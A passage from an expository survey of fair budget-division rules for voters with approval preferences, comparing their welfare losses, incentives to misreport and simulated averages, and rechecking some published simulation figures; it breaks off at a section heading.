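This means that with 100 agents, no other mixture could give everyone more than 1.93 times as much, and with 1,000 agents the limit is 3.7. The guarantee shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, and Aziz and colleagues construct profiles where the outcome is close to the guaranteed minimum.

One such profile has 1,000 agents in two groups. The 100 agents in the first group all like a. Each of the 900 agents in the second group likes a personal alternative, which ten agents in the first group also like, and ten alternatives that she shares with other members of her own group. Each personal alternative has 11 supporters, and each shared one has ten.

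Because of that one extra supporter, each of the 900 spends her share on her personal alternative and has a utility of 0.001, while each of the first 100 has 0.19. If alternative a instead received two thirds of the budget and the shared alternatives split the rest evenly, everyone would have at least 3.5 times as much utility, with 0.0037 for each of the 900 and 0.67 for each of the first 100.

Random priority can be far less efficient. Its guarantee is at most of order $\ln(n)/n$, which shrinks much faster than $n^{-1/3}$. This is because it sometimes selects an alternative whose few supporters happen to come early in the order. Suppose six agents form two teams of three. Each team has an alternative that all its members like, and each agent also shares another alternative with one member of the other team. The conditional utilitarian rule gives each team's alternative half of the budget,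 so everyone has utility 0.5. Random priority gives a third of the budget to the alternatives shared across teams, so everyone has utility 0.44.

Aziz and colleagues prove that whenever random priority picks a Pareto efficient mixture, the conditional utilitarian rule does too. With at most four agents or at most three alternatives, both rules are always Pareto efficient. Random priority is also harder to compute than the conditional utilitarian rule, which only requires counting each alternative's supporters. A group can run random priority as a lottery by drawing one order of the agents, but to divide a budget it needs the exact average over all orders, and no fast way to compute this is known.

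### Counting only the agents who still have money

In the 1,000-agent profile, the conditional utilitarian rule goes wrong because it counts supporters who will spend their money elsewhere. Ten of the 11 supporters of each personal alternative spend their whole share on alternative *a*. The *maximum payment rule*, which Aziz and colleagues study in their paper on simple payment schemes, avoids this. It funds the most popular alternative with its supporters' shares, removes those supporters, recounts support among the remaining agents, and repeats.

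After the rule chooses $a$, each personal alternative has one supporter left and each shared alternative has ten, so the 900 agents pool their shares in groups of ten. Each of them now has a utility of at least 0.01, ten times as much as before, while the first 100 agents fall from 0.19 to 0.10. The welfare ratio falls only from 0.199 to 0.19. In general, the rule gives every group with a common alternative at least half the average utility that average fair share requires. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, such a group can get only a fraction of order $1/n$ of that requirement.

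The maximum payment rule is still not always Pareto efficient. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) describes the *sequential utilitarian rule*, which is always efficient. It gives every agent a weight of 1 and lets the supporters of the most popular alternative spend their shares on it. It then raises the weights of the remaining agents until the total weight behind another alternative matches the total behind the first, and lets that alternative's supporters spend their shares. This continues until all shares are gone.

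In the five-agent profile, agents 1, 2 and 5 spend on d, which has a weight of 3. When the weights of agents 3 and 4 reach 1.5, a also has a weight of 3, while b and c have 2.5. Agents 3 and 4 therefore spend on a, which gives the Nash mixture. In every profile, the final mixture maximises the weighted sum of utilities. A change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise that sum, so no such change exists.

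### The conflict with honest reporting

Agents can gain by lying about their preferences under the maximum payment rule and the sequential utilitarian rule, but not under the conditional utilitarian rule. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, an honest agent's own share already goes entirely to alternatives she likes, so a lie can help her only by changing where other agents' money goes. If she hides an alternative she likes, it loses a supporter, and their money can only move away from it. If she claims to like something she dislikes, it gains a supporter and may attract money from alternatives she does like. Agents cannot gain by lying under random priority either.

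Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved that no rule that treats all agents alike and all alternatives alike can combine this immunity with Pareto efficiency and individual fair share. Their proof needs at least 17 alternatives. Brandl and colleagues give a much shorter proof, which uses the five-agent profile and assumes only that every agent gets something.

Suppose agent 4 really likes a and d. Then swapping a with b and agent 4 with agent 5 leaves the profile unchanged, so the rule must give a and b equal shares. These shares cannot be zero, because agent 3 likes only a and b. Agent 4 dislikes b, so her utility is below 1.

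If agent 4 claims to like a and c instead, we get the profile in the table, where b and c are interchangeable and so get equal shares. If these shares were positive, moving b's share to d and c's share to a would help agent 1 and hurt nobody. An efficient rule must therefore give b and c nothing and divide everything between a and d. Agent 4 actually likes both a and d, so lying raises her utility to 1.

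This lie raises her utility from 0.87 to 1 under the Nash rule but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 under the conditional utilitarian rule.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues had conjectured that the impossibility holds even if fairness requires only that nobody gets zero. Brandl and colleagues proved this for at least four alternatives and at least six agents, without assuming that the rule treats agents or alternatives alike. They used a computer to search for a contradiction, and their proof uses 386 profiles. Duddy proved that a rule which treats agents and alternatives alike can combine group fair share, Pareto efficiency and honesty if and only if there are at most four agents or at most three alternatives.

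### How much an agent can gain by lying

In larger votes, a group that wants fairness and Pareto efficiency must accept some incentive to lie. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, by Aziz and colleagues, compares the egalitarian and Nash rules, and the table adds other rules to that comparison. The last column again gives the largest factor by which an agent can multiply her utility by lying, so 1 means that lying never helps.

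| Rule | Pareto efficient | Group fair share | Largest gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | no | 1 |
| Conditional utilitarian | no | yes | 1 |
| Random priority | no | yes | 1 |
| Maximum payment | no | yes | order $n$ |
| Sequential utilitarian | yes | yes | order $n$ |
| Egalitarian | yes | no | order $m$ |
| Nash | yes | yes | 2 |

Under the maximum payment rule, a single false vote can change the order in which alternatives receive money. Suppose that among 100 agents, 47 like only a, three like a and b, 48 like b and c, and two like only c. Alternative b has 51 supporters and gets 51% of the budget. The 47 agents who like only a then fund a, and c gets 2%. If one of the two agents who like only c claims to like a as well, a and b tie at 51 supporters. If the tie goes to a, the 48 agents who like b and c still have their money and spend it on c, as does the remaining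 agent who likes only c. Then c gets 49%, and the liar's utility rises from 0.02 to 0.49.

The Nash rule's limit of 2 follows from the inequality $\sum_i v_i/u_i \le n$, where $u_i$ are the utilities under honest reporting and $v_i$ those after the lie. Aziz and colleagues prove that adding one voter reduces the product of the other agents' utilities by at most a factor of $e$, about 2.72, so the lie cannot reduce it by more than that either. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the other agents' ratios $v_i/u_i$ therefore add up to at least $(n-1)e^{-1/(n-1)}$, which is more than $n-2$. The liar's ratio must then be less than 2, because all the ratios together add up to at most $n$.

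The same limit holds for graded utilities and for groups, so no group can more than double every member's utility by lying. Aziz and colleagues also prove that no Pareto efficient rule with group fair share has a smaller limit, provided that it treats agents alike and alternatives alike and that deleting an alternative with no share never changes its outcome. Mixing the Nash outcome with an even split over all alternatives reduces the gain from lying. But the reduction is noticeable only when the Nash outcome gets very little weight, and the mixture then loses the properties that made the Nash rule attractive.

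### Equal shares when agents are still learning what they like

The rules so far assume that agents know which alternatives they like. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) study a group that has to learn this by trying them. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. In their version, each pick gives every agent a reward, which may differ between agents.

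Caiata and colleagues call a mixture procedurally fair if the agents could produce it by each putting $1/n$ on her favourite, the option with the highest average reward for her. This is group fair share with favourites in place of liked alternatives. They score a mixture that falls short by the total share of it that agents can place on their favourites. If two agents favour a, one favours b and the mixture is half a and half b, the two who favour a can place only 1/2 on it, although they control 2/3. The third agent can place her full 1/3 on b, so the score is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

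For each agent, their algorithm lists the options that could still be her favourite, given the rewards so far. It then applies the Nash rule as if each agent liked exactly the options on her list. In round $t$, it tries a random option with probability $t^{-(1-\gamma)}$ so that the estimates keep improving. With $\gamma = 1/2$, it makes about 200 random trials in the first 10,000 rounds.

Caiata and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds in which any agent's list is wrong grows more slowly than the total number of rounds. But the bound gets much larger as the smallest gap between an agent's favourite and a non-favourite shrinks. With $\gamma = 1/2$, halving that gap multiplies the main learning term by 16.

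Counting only favourites can lose far more welfare than the conditional utilitarian rule does with approval preferences. Suppose each of ten agents values its own private option at 1, a common option at 0.99 and everything else at 0. Procedural fairness gives each private option a tenth of the rounds, so total utility per round is 1. Choosing the common option every time would give 9.9, so the welfare ratio is 0.10. The Nash rule, applied to the actual values, would always choose the common option.

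Caiata and colleagues accept this loss, which was small on average in their simulations, in exchange for an equal voice. They argue that a good second choice does not make up for never having a say. If one child always gets the back-right seat of a car and another alternates between the front and the back-left, their average satisfaction may be similar, but only the second ever sits in front. They also cite research on how people judge procedures, including the case of a woman whose traffic ticket was dismissed but who left court angry because the judge had not heard her evidence.

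## Average losses on random approval profiles

The profiles used to prove the worst-case bounds contain one crowd and many isolated agents, and few real groups look like that. To estimate how much welfare a fair rule typically loses, researchers generate many random profiles, apply each rule to them and average the welfare ratios. These averages are far higher than the worst-case ratios, but they depend heavily on the model used to generate the profiles.

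### Three random societies

Michorzewski and colleagues used three models, which differ in which alternatives the agents like. In each model, every agent first draws a number $k$ between 1 and $m$, with all values equally likely, which governs how many alternatives she likes. With ten alternatives she likes 5.5 on average, so the average alternative is liked by 55% of the agents.

Under impartial culture, an agent likes each alternative with probability $k/m$, independently of the other alternatives. If she likes none, the simulation assigns her one at random. Agents do not form camps with similar preferences.

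The spatial model places agents and alternatives at random in a square, and each agent likes the $k$ alternatives nearest to her. The square could represent a town where residents want facilities close to home, or voters' positions on two political questions. Alternatives near the centre are close to more agents than those in the corners, which appeal mostly to agents nearby. Michorzewski and colleagues got similar results when every agent liked the same number of alternatives, or all alternatives within a random distance.

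The Mallows model starts from three random rankings of the alternatives. Each agent picks one of the three at random, makes an imperfect copy of it and likes the first $k$ alternatives on her copy. This resembles an electorate with three parties of about equal size, where members of the same party broadly agree on what is best but differ in how many alternatives they like.

The copying errors follow a formula that the statistician Colin Mallows proposed in 1957. A copy's probability is multiplied by a number $\varphi$ between 0 and 1 for each pair of alternatives it puts in the opposite order. With three alternatives and $\varphi = 1/2$, an agent copies the ranking exactly with probability 38% and reverses it completely with probability 5%.

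Michorzewski and colleagues do not give their value of $\varphi$, although it makes a large difference. Dividing the budget evenly among ten alternatives would keep about 70% of the highest possible welfare with $\varphi = 0$, where everyone has the same ranking, and about 96% with $\varphi = 1$ and 1,000 agents, where all rankings are equally likely.

### Groups of 3 to 20 agents

In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin tested four rules under impartial culture. They drew 100 profiles for each of the 36 combinations of 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 agents with 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 alternatives. They ran random priority only for up to ten agents, because ten agents can already be ordered in 3.6 million ways.

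The table gives the average welfare ratio for some of these combinations, with the lowest of the 100 ratios in brackets.

| Agents | Alternatives | Conditional utilitarian | Nash | Random priority | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.93 (0.83) | 0.95 (0.83) | 0.95 (0.83) | 0.93 (0.75) |
| 3 | 20 | 0.995 (0.83) | 0.96 (0.71) | 0.99 (0.83) | 0.84 (0.37) |
| 5 | 5 | 0.95 (0.73) | 0.93 (0.78) | 0.93 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.39) |
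| 10 | 3 | 0.92 (0.80) | 0.89 (0.75) | 0.88 (0.78) | 0.82 (0.58) |
| 10 | 10 | 0.96 (0.86) | 0.91 (0.78) | 0.90 (0.81) | 0.76 (0.43) |
| 20 | 20 | 0.96 (0.87) | 0.89 (0.79) | not run | 0.81 (0.57) |

The conditional utilitarian rule averages between 0.91 and 0.995 in all 36 combinations. Moulin describes the rule as more than 90% efficient under impartial culture, and lists its expected inefficiency as an open theoretical question. Each average comes from only 100 profiles, so differences of about 0.01 between entries may be due to chance.

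Some of the Nash and egalitarian entries cannot be right, however.

### Checking the figures with three agents

With three agents, we can work out every possible welfare ratio by hand. If all three like the same alternative, each rule gives it the whole budget and the group loses nothing. If no two agents like the same alternative, total welfare is 1 however the group divides the budget among the alternatives they like. If all three agents like no common alternative, but each likes one that another agent also likes, each rule spends only on alternatives that two agents like. Total welfare is then 2, the highest possible.

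The group loses welfare only when two agents like a common alternative and the third likes nothing that either of them likes. The best possible total is again 2. The egalitarian rule gives the pair's alternative half of the budget, for a total of 1.5 and a ratio of 0.75. The other three rules give it two thirds, for a total of 5/3 and a ratio of 5/6, or 0.833.

Each rule therefore has only two possible ratios with three agents, so we can calculate from its average how many of the 100 profiles involved a loss. The conditional utilitarian rule's average for three alternatives is 0.9333. Each loss is 1/6, so 40 profiles involved one. For 20 alternatives the average is 0.995, so three profiles did. With three agents, all six averages for this rule and all six for random priority correspond to a whole number of profiles. Every minimum for these two rules is 0.8333, as expected.

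These counts also show that each rule was tested on its own set of random profiles. With three alternatives, the conditional utilitarian rule had a loss on 40 profiles and random priority on 31. The two rules have the same ratio on every profile with three agents, so random priority's higher average with three alternatives is due only to the difference in profiles.

The Nash and egalitarian tables include impossibly low ratios. With 20 alternatives, the lowest Nash ratio is 0.71, although the rule can never fall below 0.83. The lowest egalitarian ratio is 0.37, half the true minimum.

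The averages are wrong too. The next table compares the average losses Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin report for three agents with the losses we would expect. We calculated the expected losses from the 200 profiles drawn for the conditional utilitarian rule and random priority, assuming a loss of 1/6 under the Nash rule and 1/4 under the egalitarian rule whenever a profile involves a loss.

| Alternatives | Profiles with a loss, out of 200 | Nash: reported loss | Nash: expected loss | Egalitarian: reported loss | Egalitarian: expected loss |
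|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71 | 5.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 33 | 3.5% | 2.8% | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 14 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 19.3% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 7 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 15.9% | 0.9% |

With three alternatives, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With 20, the reported Nash loss is about six times too high and the reported egalitarian loss about 18 times too high.

The egalitarian figures also contain errors for larger groups. With five agents the ratio cannot be lower than 0.56, but five of the six minimums in the table are below that. With seven agents it cannot be lower than 0.44, but one of the minimums is 0.36.

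The Nash errors may come from the software, since researchers usually approximate the Nash rule with a general-purpose optimisation program. If the program stops too early, it leaves some money on alternatives that the exact rule would drop, and there are more of these when there are more alternatives overall. This would explain why the lowest Nash ratio is off by only 0.002 with three alternatives but by 0.12 with 20.

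The egalitarian errors are larger and harder to explain. Maximising the lowest utility and skipping the later stages of the rule would not seem to explain them for three agents, because any mixture that maximises the lowest utility then has a ratio of at least 0.75.

### What survives the check

The conditional utilitarian figures for larger groups are also arithmetically consistent. Under this rule, the welfare ratio is always a whole number divided by $n$ times the number of agents who approve the most popular alternative. For example, with 20 agents and three alternatives, the lowest ratio in the table is 0.8038, which is 209/(20 × 13). The other minimums for the rule also have this form.

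The results for three alternatives look sound for all four rules. With three agents, the egalitarian rule's lowest ratio is exactly 0.75, and its average corresponds to 27 profiles with a loss. The average losses for groups of 5 to 20 agents choosing among three alternatives are as follows.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 6% to 9% |
| Nash | 8% to 11% |
| Random priority (up to ten agents) | 10% to 12% |
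| Egalitarian | 15% to 18% |

The order of the rules therefore still holds, and theory supports it for the conditional utilitarian rule, which never has less welfare than the Nash rule or random priority. The egalitarian rule's apparent sharp decline with more alternatives is incorrect. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin write that its lowest ratios drop rapidly as the numbers of agents and alternatives grow. In their table, the lowest ratio with three agents falls from 0.75 to 0.37 as the number of alternatives rises, but the true figure is 0.75 throughout.

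The gap between the conditional utilitarian rule and the Nash rule is also uncertain when there are many alternatives. With 20 agents and 20 alternatives, the gap in the table is 0.07, but some of that may come from the same error that lowers the Nash ratios for three agents.

### A thousand agents in each society

Michorzewski and colleagues tested much larger groups, with 10 to 1,000 agents and 2 to 100 alternatives. They drew 500 profiles for each of 224 combinations, or 112,000 profiles per model.

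The comparison also included *point voting*, which gives each alternative a share of the budget proportional to its number of supporters. In the four-voter profile, the alternatives have 3, 2, 2 and 2 supporters, so *a* gets a third of the budget and the others get two ninths each. The welfare ratio is 0.78.

Point voting is fair to alternatives but not to agents. Suppose one agent likes a, b and c, another likes only d and a third likes only e. Each alternative has one supporter, so each gets a fifth of the budget. The first agent has utility 3/5 and the other two have 1/5 each, which is less than the 1/3 that individual fair share requires. The rule still has the same worst-case welfare ratio as the Nash rule, $2/(1+\sqrt{m})$ when $m$ is a perfect square. Its welfare ratio is the sum of the squared numbers of supporters, divided by the largest number of supporters times their sum. This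 expression is also the lower bound implied by average fair share.

The table shows the average ratios for 1,000 agents with 10 and 50 alternatives.

| Rule | Square, 10 | Square, 50 | Impartial culture, 10 | Impartial culture, 50 | Mallows, 10 | Mallows, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Nash | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
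| Point voting | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Uncoordinated equal shares | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Egalitarian | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Michorzewski and colleagues write that the conditional utilitarian rule achieves at least 96% on average in all three models, that the Nash rule achieves at least 86%, and that the differences between the models are small. The table does not support these claims. In the square, the conditional utilitarian rule achieves 92% or 93%, and the Nash rule achieves 85% with 50 alternatives. The 96% figure matches the conditional utilitarian rule's average over the three models for ten alternatives.

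Losses also differ widely between models. With ten alternatives, the Nash rule loses 3% under impartial culture and 14% in the square, while the egalitarian rule loses 3% and 28%. The conditional utilitarian rule has the smallest loss in every column and the Nash rule is second or tied for second, so the order of these two rules is robust, but the size of the loss depends on the model.

### Why impartial culture makes every rule look good

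Under impartial culture with 1,000 agents and ten alternatives, even a rule that ignored the ballots and divided the budget evenly would have a welfare ratio of about 0.965, because the average alternative has 550 supporters and the most popular one has only about 20 more. With 50 alternatives, the ratio would be about 0.95.

With ten alternatives, the egalitarian rule divides the budget evenly because each alternative has on average about 13 agents who like nothing else. Its average is 0.97 because the alternatives differ little in popularity, so this figure is not evidence that the rule handles conflict well. Point voting and uncoordinated equal shares have the same averages as the egalitarian rule in both columns for the same reason.

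In the square, the average alternative again has 550 supporters. About 100 of the 1,000 agents have $k = 1$ and like only the nearest alternative. In most profiles every alternative has at least one such agent, so the egalitarian rule divides the budget evenly here too. A ratio of 0.72 then implies that the most popular alternative has about 760 supporters (550/0.72).

The utilitarian rule would give the whole budget to this alternative, which usually lies near the centre. About a quarter of the agents would get nothing, mostly people who live far from the centre and like few alternatives. Fair rules lose welfare in the square because they include these agents. The conditional utilitarian rule includes them with the smallest welfare loss, because every agent who likes the central alternative gives it her whole share, and only the others spend theirs elsewhere.

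The egalitarian rule can do worse than an even division. An even division's welfare ratio cannot fall much below 0.55 in this setting, because the average alternative has about 550 supporters and the most popular one has at most 1,000. The egalitarian rule's lowest ratio among the 500 profiles is 0.49. This can happen when a popular central alternative has close neighbours on every side, so that no agent approves it alone. The rule may then give it nothing and spend the budget on less popular alternatives that some agent depends on.

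### Lowest ratios and the order of the rules

The lowest ratios in the samples vary even more between models than the averages do. With ten alternatives, they are as follows.

| Rule | Square | Impartial culture | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Nash | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Point voting | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Uncoordinated equal shares | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
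| Egalitarian | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

Under the Mallows model, the egalitarian rule's lowest ratio is 0.25 below its average, compared with 0.07 under impartial culture. Adding agents averages out their individual deviations from the reference rankings, but each profile still has only three of these rankings. If all three put the same alternative near the top, that alternative is far more popular than the rest, and a rule that spreads the budget widely loses much more welfare than when the rankings have little in common.

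All of these ratios are far above the worst cases. For ten alternatives, the conditional utilitarian and Nash rules guarantee a ratio of at least 0.48, and the egalitarian rule at least 0.10.

The worst-case guarantees are also a poor guide to which rules do well on average. The conditional utilitarian rule, the Nash rule and point voting all have the same guarantee of about 0.25 for 50 alternatives, but in the square they average 0.93, 0.85 and 0.74. Point voting barely beats uncoordinated equal shares and the egalitarian rule, which average 0.73 and 0.72 despite having much weaker guarantees. The average seems to depend on whether agents who like several alternatives concentrate their money on a popular one. The conditional utilitarian rule makes them do this, the Nash rule partly does, and the other three rules spread the money more widely.

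### Later simulations

*Participatory Funding Coordination* (2021) simulates a related problem, in which agents bring their own money and the group funds each project in full or not at all. An agent's utility is the total price of the funded projects she likes. One set of profiles represents 3 to 6 housemates choosing among 5 to 12 items for a shared house, with individual budgets of 300 to 600 and prices of 50 to 1,000, based on Australian rents and furniture prices. The other represents crowdfunding, with 20 to 50 donors who have up to 400 each and 3 to 8 projects that cost 1,000 to 10,000.

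As with mixtures, the Nash rule lost considerably less total utility than the egalitarian rule, and it reduced the worst-off agent's utility considerably less than the utilitarian rule did.

The simulations also tested fairness conditions on payments. Requiring that nobody pay more than the utility she receives significantly reduced, on average, both total utility and the utility of the worst-off agent. A stronger condition, that each agent's money goes only to projects she likes, added relatively little to the loss. Both conditions reduced welfare more in the shared house than in crowdfunding, where many donors chose among a few expensive projects. These are averages, and in some profiles no project meets the conditions and everyone ends up with nothing.

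The newest simulations, in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, use models with the same names as those of Michorzewski and colleagues but measure how much an agent could gain by lying. Aziz and colleagues drew 1,000 profiles for each group size from 10 to 100 agents, with ten alternatives. For welfare, they cite the 2020 results.

In their version of impartial culture, each agent likes each alternative with probability 0.3, so she likes three of the ten on average, compared with 5.5 in the earlier version. With 1,000 agents, an even division of the budget would keep about 93% of the best possible welfare here, compared with 96.5% in the earlier version. Averages from two studies that both use "impartial culture" are therefore not directly comparable.

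As with the welfare losses, the gains from lying differ between the worst case and the average. In the worst case, the sequential utilitarian rule allows far larger gains than the Nash rule. But in the simulations with 100 agents, the largest gain under the sequential utilitarian rule averaged 10% to 17%, depending on the model, about the same as under the Nash rule. Some agent could gain by lying in 70% to 92% of profiles under the sequential utilitarian rule and in all profiles under the Nash rule.

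The maximum payment rule did badly on both measures. Its largest gain averaged 29% under the Mallows model and 152% under impartial culture, and in one profile an agent could multiply her utility by 37. Neither welfare study tested the maximum payment rule or the sequential utilitarian rule. Both rules satisfy group fair share, so on any profile their welfare is at most that of the conditional utilitarian rule.

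## How the numbers of agents and alternatives change the gap

The worst-case ratios of fair rules fall as a group grows or considers more alternatives, but the average ratios often rise. Suppose each of three agents independently likes each alternative with probability 1/2. The egalitarian rule then achieves, on average, 94.4% of the maximum welfare with two alternatives and 99.5% with ten. Its worst case is 75% for both numbers of alternatives.

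### Why the worst case cannot recover

Adding alternatives can never improve the worst case. If the profile with the lowest ratio gains an alternative that nobody likes, the egalitarian, Nash and conditional utilitarian rules give it no weight, so the ratio stays the same. The larger setting also contains new profiles, which may be worse. Doubling the number of agents can't improve the worst case either. If every agent gets an identical twin, all three rules choose the same mixture as before, so the worst case for 20 agents is at least as bad as for ten.

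An average, by contrast, weights each profile by its probability, and the hard profiles quickly become improbable. In the 12-agent profile with ten alternatives, every agent likes exactly one alternative. If each agent tosses a coin for each alternative to decide whether to like it, and starts again if they like none, all $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ ballots are equally likely and only ten of them contain a single like. The chance that all 12 agents cast such a ballot is $(10/1023)^{12}$, less than one in $10^{24}$.

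### Exact averages for three agents

With three agents, a loss occurs only when two of them like a common alternative and the third likes nothing that either of them likes. The egalitarian rule then loses 1/4 of the welfare, and the Nash and conditional utilitarian rules lose 1/6. To find the averages, we only need to count these profiles.

Suppose the third agent is the isolated one. Each alternative is then either liked by her alone or disliked by her, and in the second case there are four combinations of likes for the other two. That makes five possibilities per alternative and $5^m$ profiles. In $4^m$ of them the other two agents have nothing in common, and in $4^m$ of them the third agent likes nothing. These two groups overlap in $3^m$ profiles, so $5^m - 2\cdot 4^m + 3^m$ remain. Dividing by the number of all profiles gives

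$$q = \frac{5^m - 2\cdot 4^m + 3^m}{(2^m-1)^3}.$$

Any of the three agents can be the isolated one, so the chance of a loss is $3q$. The average ratio is therefore $1 - 0.75q$ for the egalitarian rule and $1 - 0.5q$ for the Nash and conditional utilitarian rules.

| Alternatives | Chance of any loss | Egalitarian average | Nash and conditional utilitarian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.944 | 0.963 |
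| 3 | 21.0% | 0.948 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 13.3% | 0.967 | 0.978 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

For large $m$, $q$ shrinks like $(5/8)^m$, because an isolated agent has to avoid everything the other two like.

These averages assume that each agent likes each alternative with probability one half. Aziz and colleagues drew 200 profiles with three agents and 20 alternatives to test the conditional utilitarian rule and random priority, and seven involved a welfare loss. If the probability were one half, a loss would occur in about one in 4,000 profiles, so some of the simulated agents must have liked far fewer than half of the alternatives.

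### Few agents and many alternatives

For any fixed number of agents, enough coin tosses will eventually produce an alternative that everyone likes. A given alternative pleases all $n$ agents with probability $2^{-n}$, so the chance that at least one of the $m$ alternatives does is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-n})^m.$$

When at least one alternative is liked by everyone, the egalitarian, Nash and conditional utilitarian rules all spend everything on such alternatives, so no welfare is lost.

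With 20 alternatives, the chance that at least one pleases everyone is 93% for three agents, 47% for five and 2% for ten. Ten agents need about 710 alternatives for a 50% chance, and 20 agents need about 727,000. But the loss can disappear well before such an alternative becomes likely. With three agents and ten alternatives, no alternative pleases everyone in 26% of profiles, yet only 2% of profiles involve a loss. In the other profiles where no alternative pleases everyone, the rules can usually mix alternatives that two agents like so that everyone is included.

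Having group fair share is not enough for a rule to benefit from this. Under uncoordinated equal shares, each agent likes all of her own spending and about half of everyone else's, so her utility approaches

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{n+1}{2n}$$

as the number of alternatives grows. For three agents, this is 2/3, although one alternative would give everyone utility 1. For ten agents it is 0.55. Point voting has the same limit. These two rules end up losing a third or more of the welfare in a setting where the other three lose almost nothing.

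### Many agents and few alternatives

If each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to support each alternative, the members of a large group almost never all support the same one, but the alternatives become almost equally popular. With 1,000 agents, the number of supporters of an alternative averages 500, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}/2$, or about 16. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The most popular of ten alternatives therefore has about 524 supporters on average, and the least popular about 476.

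An even split among the ten alternatives has a welfare of about 500 and a ratio of 0.954. A rule that spent everything on the least popular alternative would still have a ratio of about 0.91. In general, with $m$ alternatives and a large number $n$ of agents, the even split loses about $e_m/\sqrt{n}$ of the maximum welfare, where $e_m$ is the average of the largest of $m$ standard normal draws. With ten alternatives, the loss is about 13% for 100 agents (after a small correction), 4.6% for 1,000 and 1.5% for 10,000.

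The conditional utilitarian rule recovers most of this. Slightly more than half of the agents like the leading alternative and give it their whole share. About half of the others do the same for the runner-up, and so on. With 1,000 agents and ten alternatives, the rule keeps about three quarters of the leader's advantage over the average alternative, so it loses about 1.2%. The Nash rule loses about 4%, because it shifts the budget only slightly towards the leaders. A larger shift would reduce the utility of agents who like few alternatives by a large percentage.

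Even with two alternatives, the loss first grows with the number of agents and then shrinks. If $A$ agents like only a, $B$ like only b, and $A > B > 0$, the best possible welfare is $n - B$. The egalitarian rule falls short of this by $(A-B)/2$, the Nash rule by $B(A-B)/(A+B)$ and the conditional utilitarian rule by $B(A-B)/n$. The table gives the average losses when each agent is equally likely to like only a, only b or both. The figures for 100 and 1,000 agents use the normal approximation.

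| Agents | Egalitarian | Nash | Conditional utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

With two agents, the egalitarian rule loses no welfare. With three, it loses welfare only when they split two to one. It does worst with around eight or nine agents, because lopsided splits are still common and a minority nearly always exists. In larger groups, the two sides become more equal in size and the loss shrinks. Aziz and colleagues observed that the ratios in their simulations "start to get worse" as the number of agents increases, but their largest groups had 20 members, which is too few to show much of the later improvement.

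### When both numbers are large

Results on random games help when there are as many alternatives as agents. In the relevant game, one player picks an alternative, an opponent picks an agent, and the first player wins a point if the agent likes the alternative. If both players can randomise, the value of the game, which is the highest average score the first player can guarantee, equals the highest utility that a mixture of alternatives can give every agent at once.

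For games whose payoffs are independent draws from a normal distribution, Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, proved that the value of a game with $n$ rows and $n$ columns is typically within order $1/n$ of the mean payoff, confirming a conjecture based on simulations in the 1980s. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, found the exact constant and extended the result to other symmetric payoffs, including fair coin tosses. If a fair coin toss decides whether each agent likes each alternative, the standard deviation of the value is about $\pi/(4n)$. With 100 agents and 100 alternatives, the egalitarian rule therefore guarantees everyone a utility of about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. It funds about half of the alternatives, but its spending is as concentrated as an equal split among 32.

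This guarantee also limits the loss under the other two rules. Let $E$ be the egalitarian rule's lowest utility and $u_i$ the utilities under the Nash rule. The Nash rule satisfies $\sum_i v_i/u_i \le n$ for the utilities $v_i$ of any mixture. Under the egalitarian mixture every $v_i$ is at least $E$, so $E\sum_i 1/u_i \le n$. The harmonic mean of the Nash utilities is therefore at least $E$, and so is their ordinary average. The conditional utilitarian rule never has less welfare than the Nash rule, so its average utility is also at least $E$.

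With 100 agents and 100 alternatives, the most popular alternative has about 63 supporters, so all three rules achieve at least about 80% (0.5/0.63) of the best possible welfare on a typical profile. By Zhou's analysis, the egalitarian rule leaves about half of the agents at the minimum utility, and the utilities of the rest follow the upper half of a normal distribution. Average utility is therefore about $0.5 + 0.35/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.535, which is about 86% of the best possible. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 alternatives, the same estimate gives 93%.

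The loss also vanishes if the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of agents. The most popular alternative may then please a fraction $p$ of the agents that is well over half, but many others are nearly as popular, each with a different random set of supporters. Splitting the budget among enough of them gives every agent a utility close to $p$. So under fair coins, the loss is substantial only for groups of moderate size.

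### Clustered opinions

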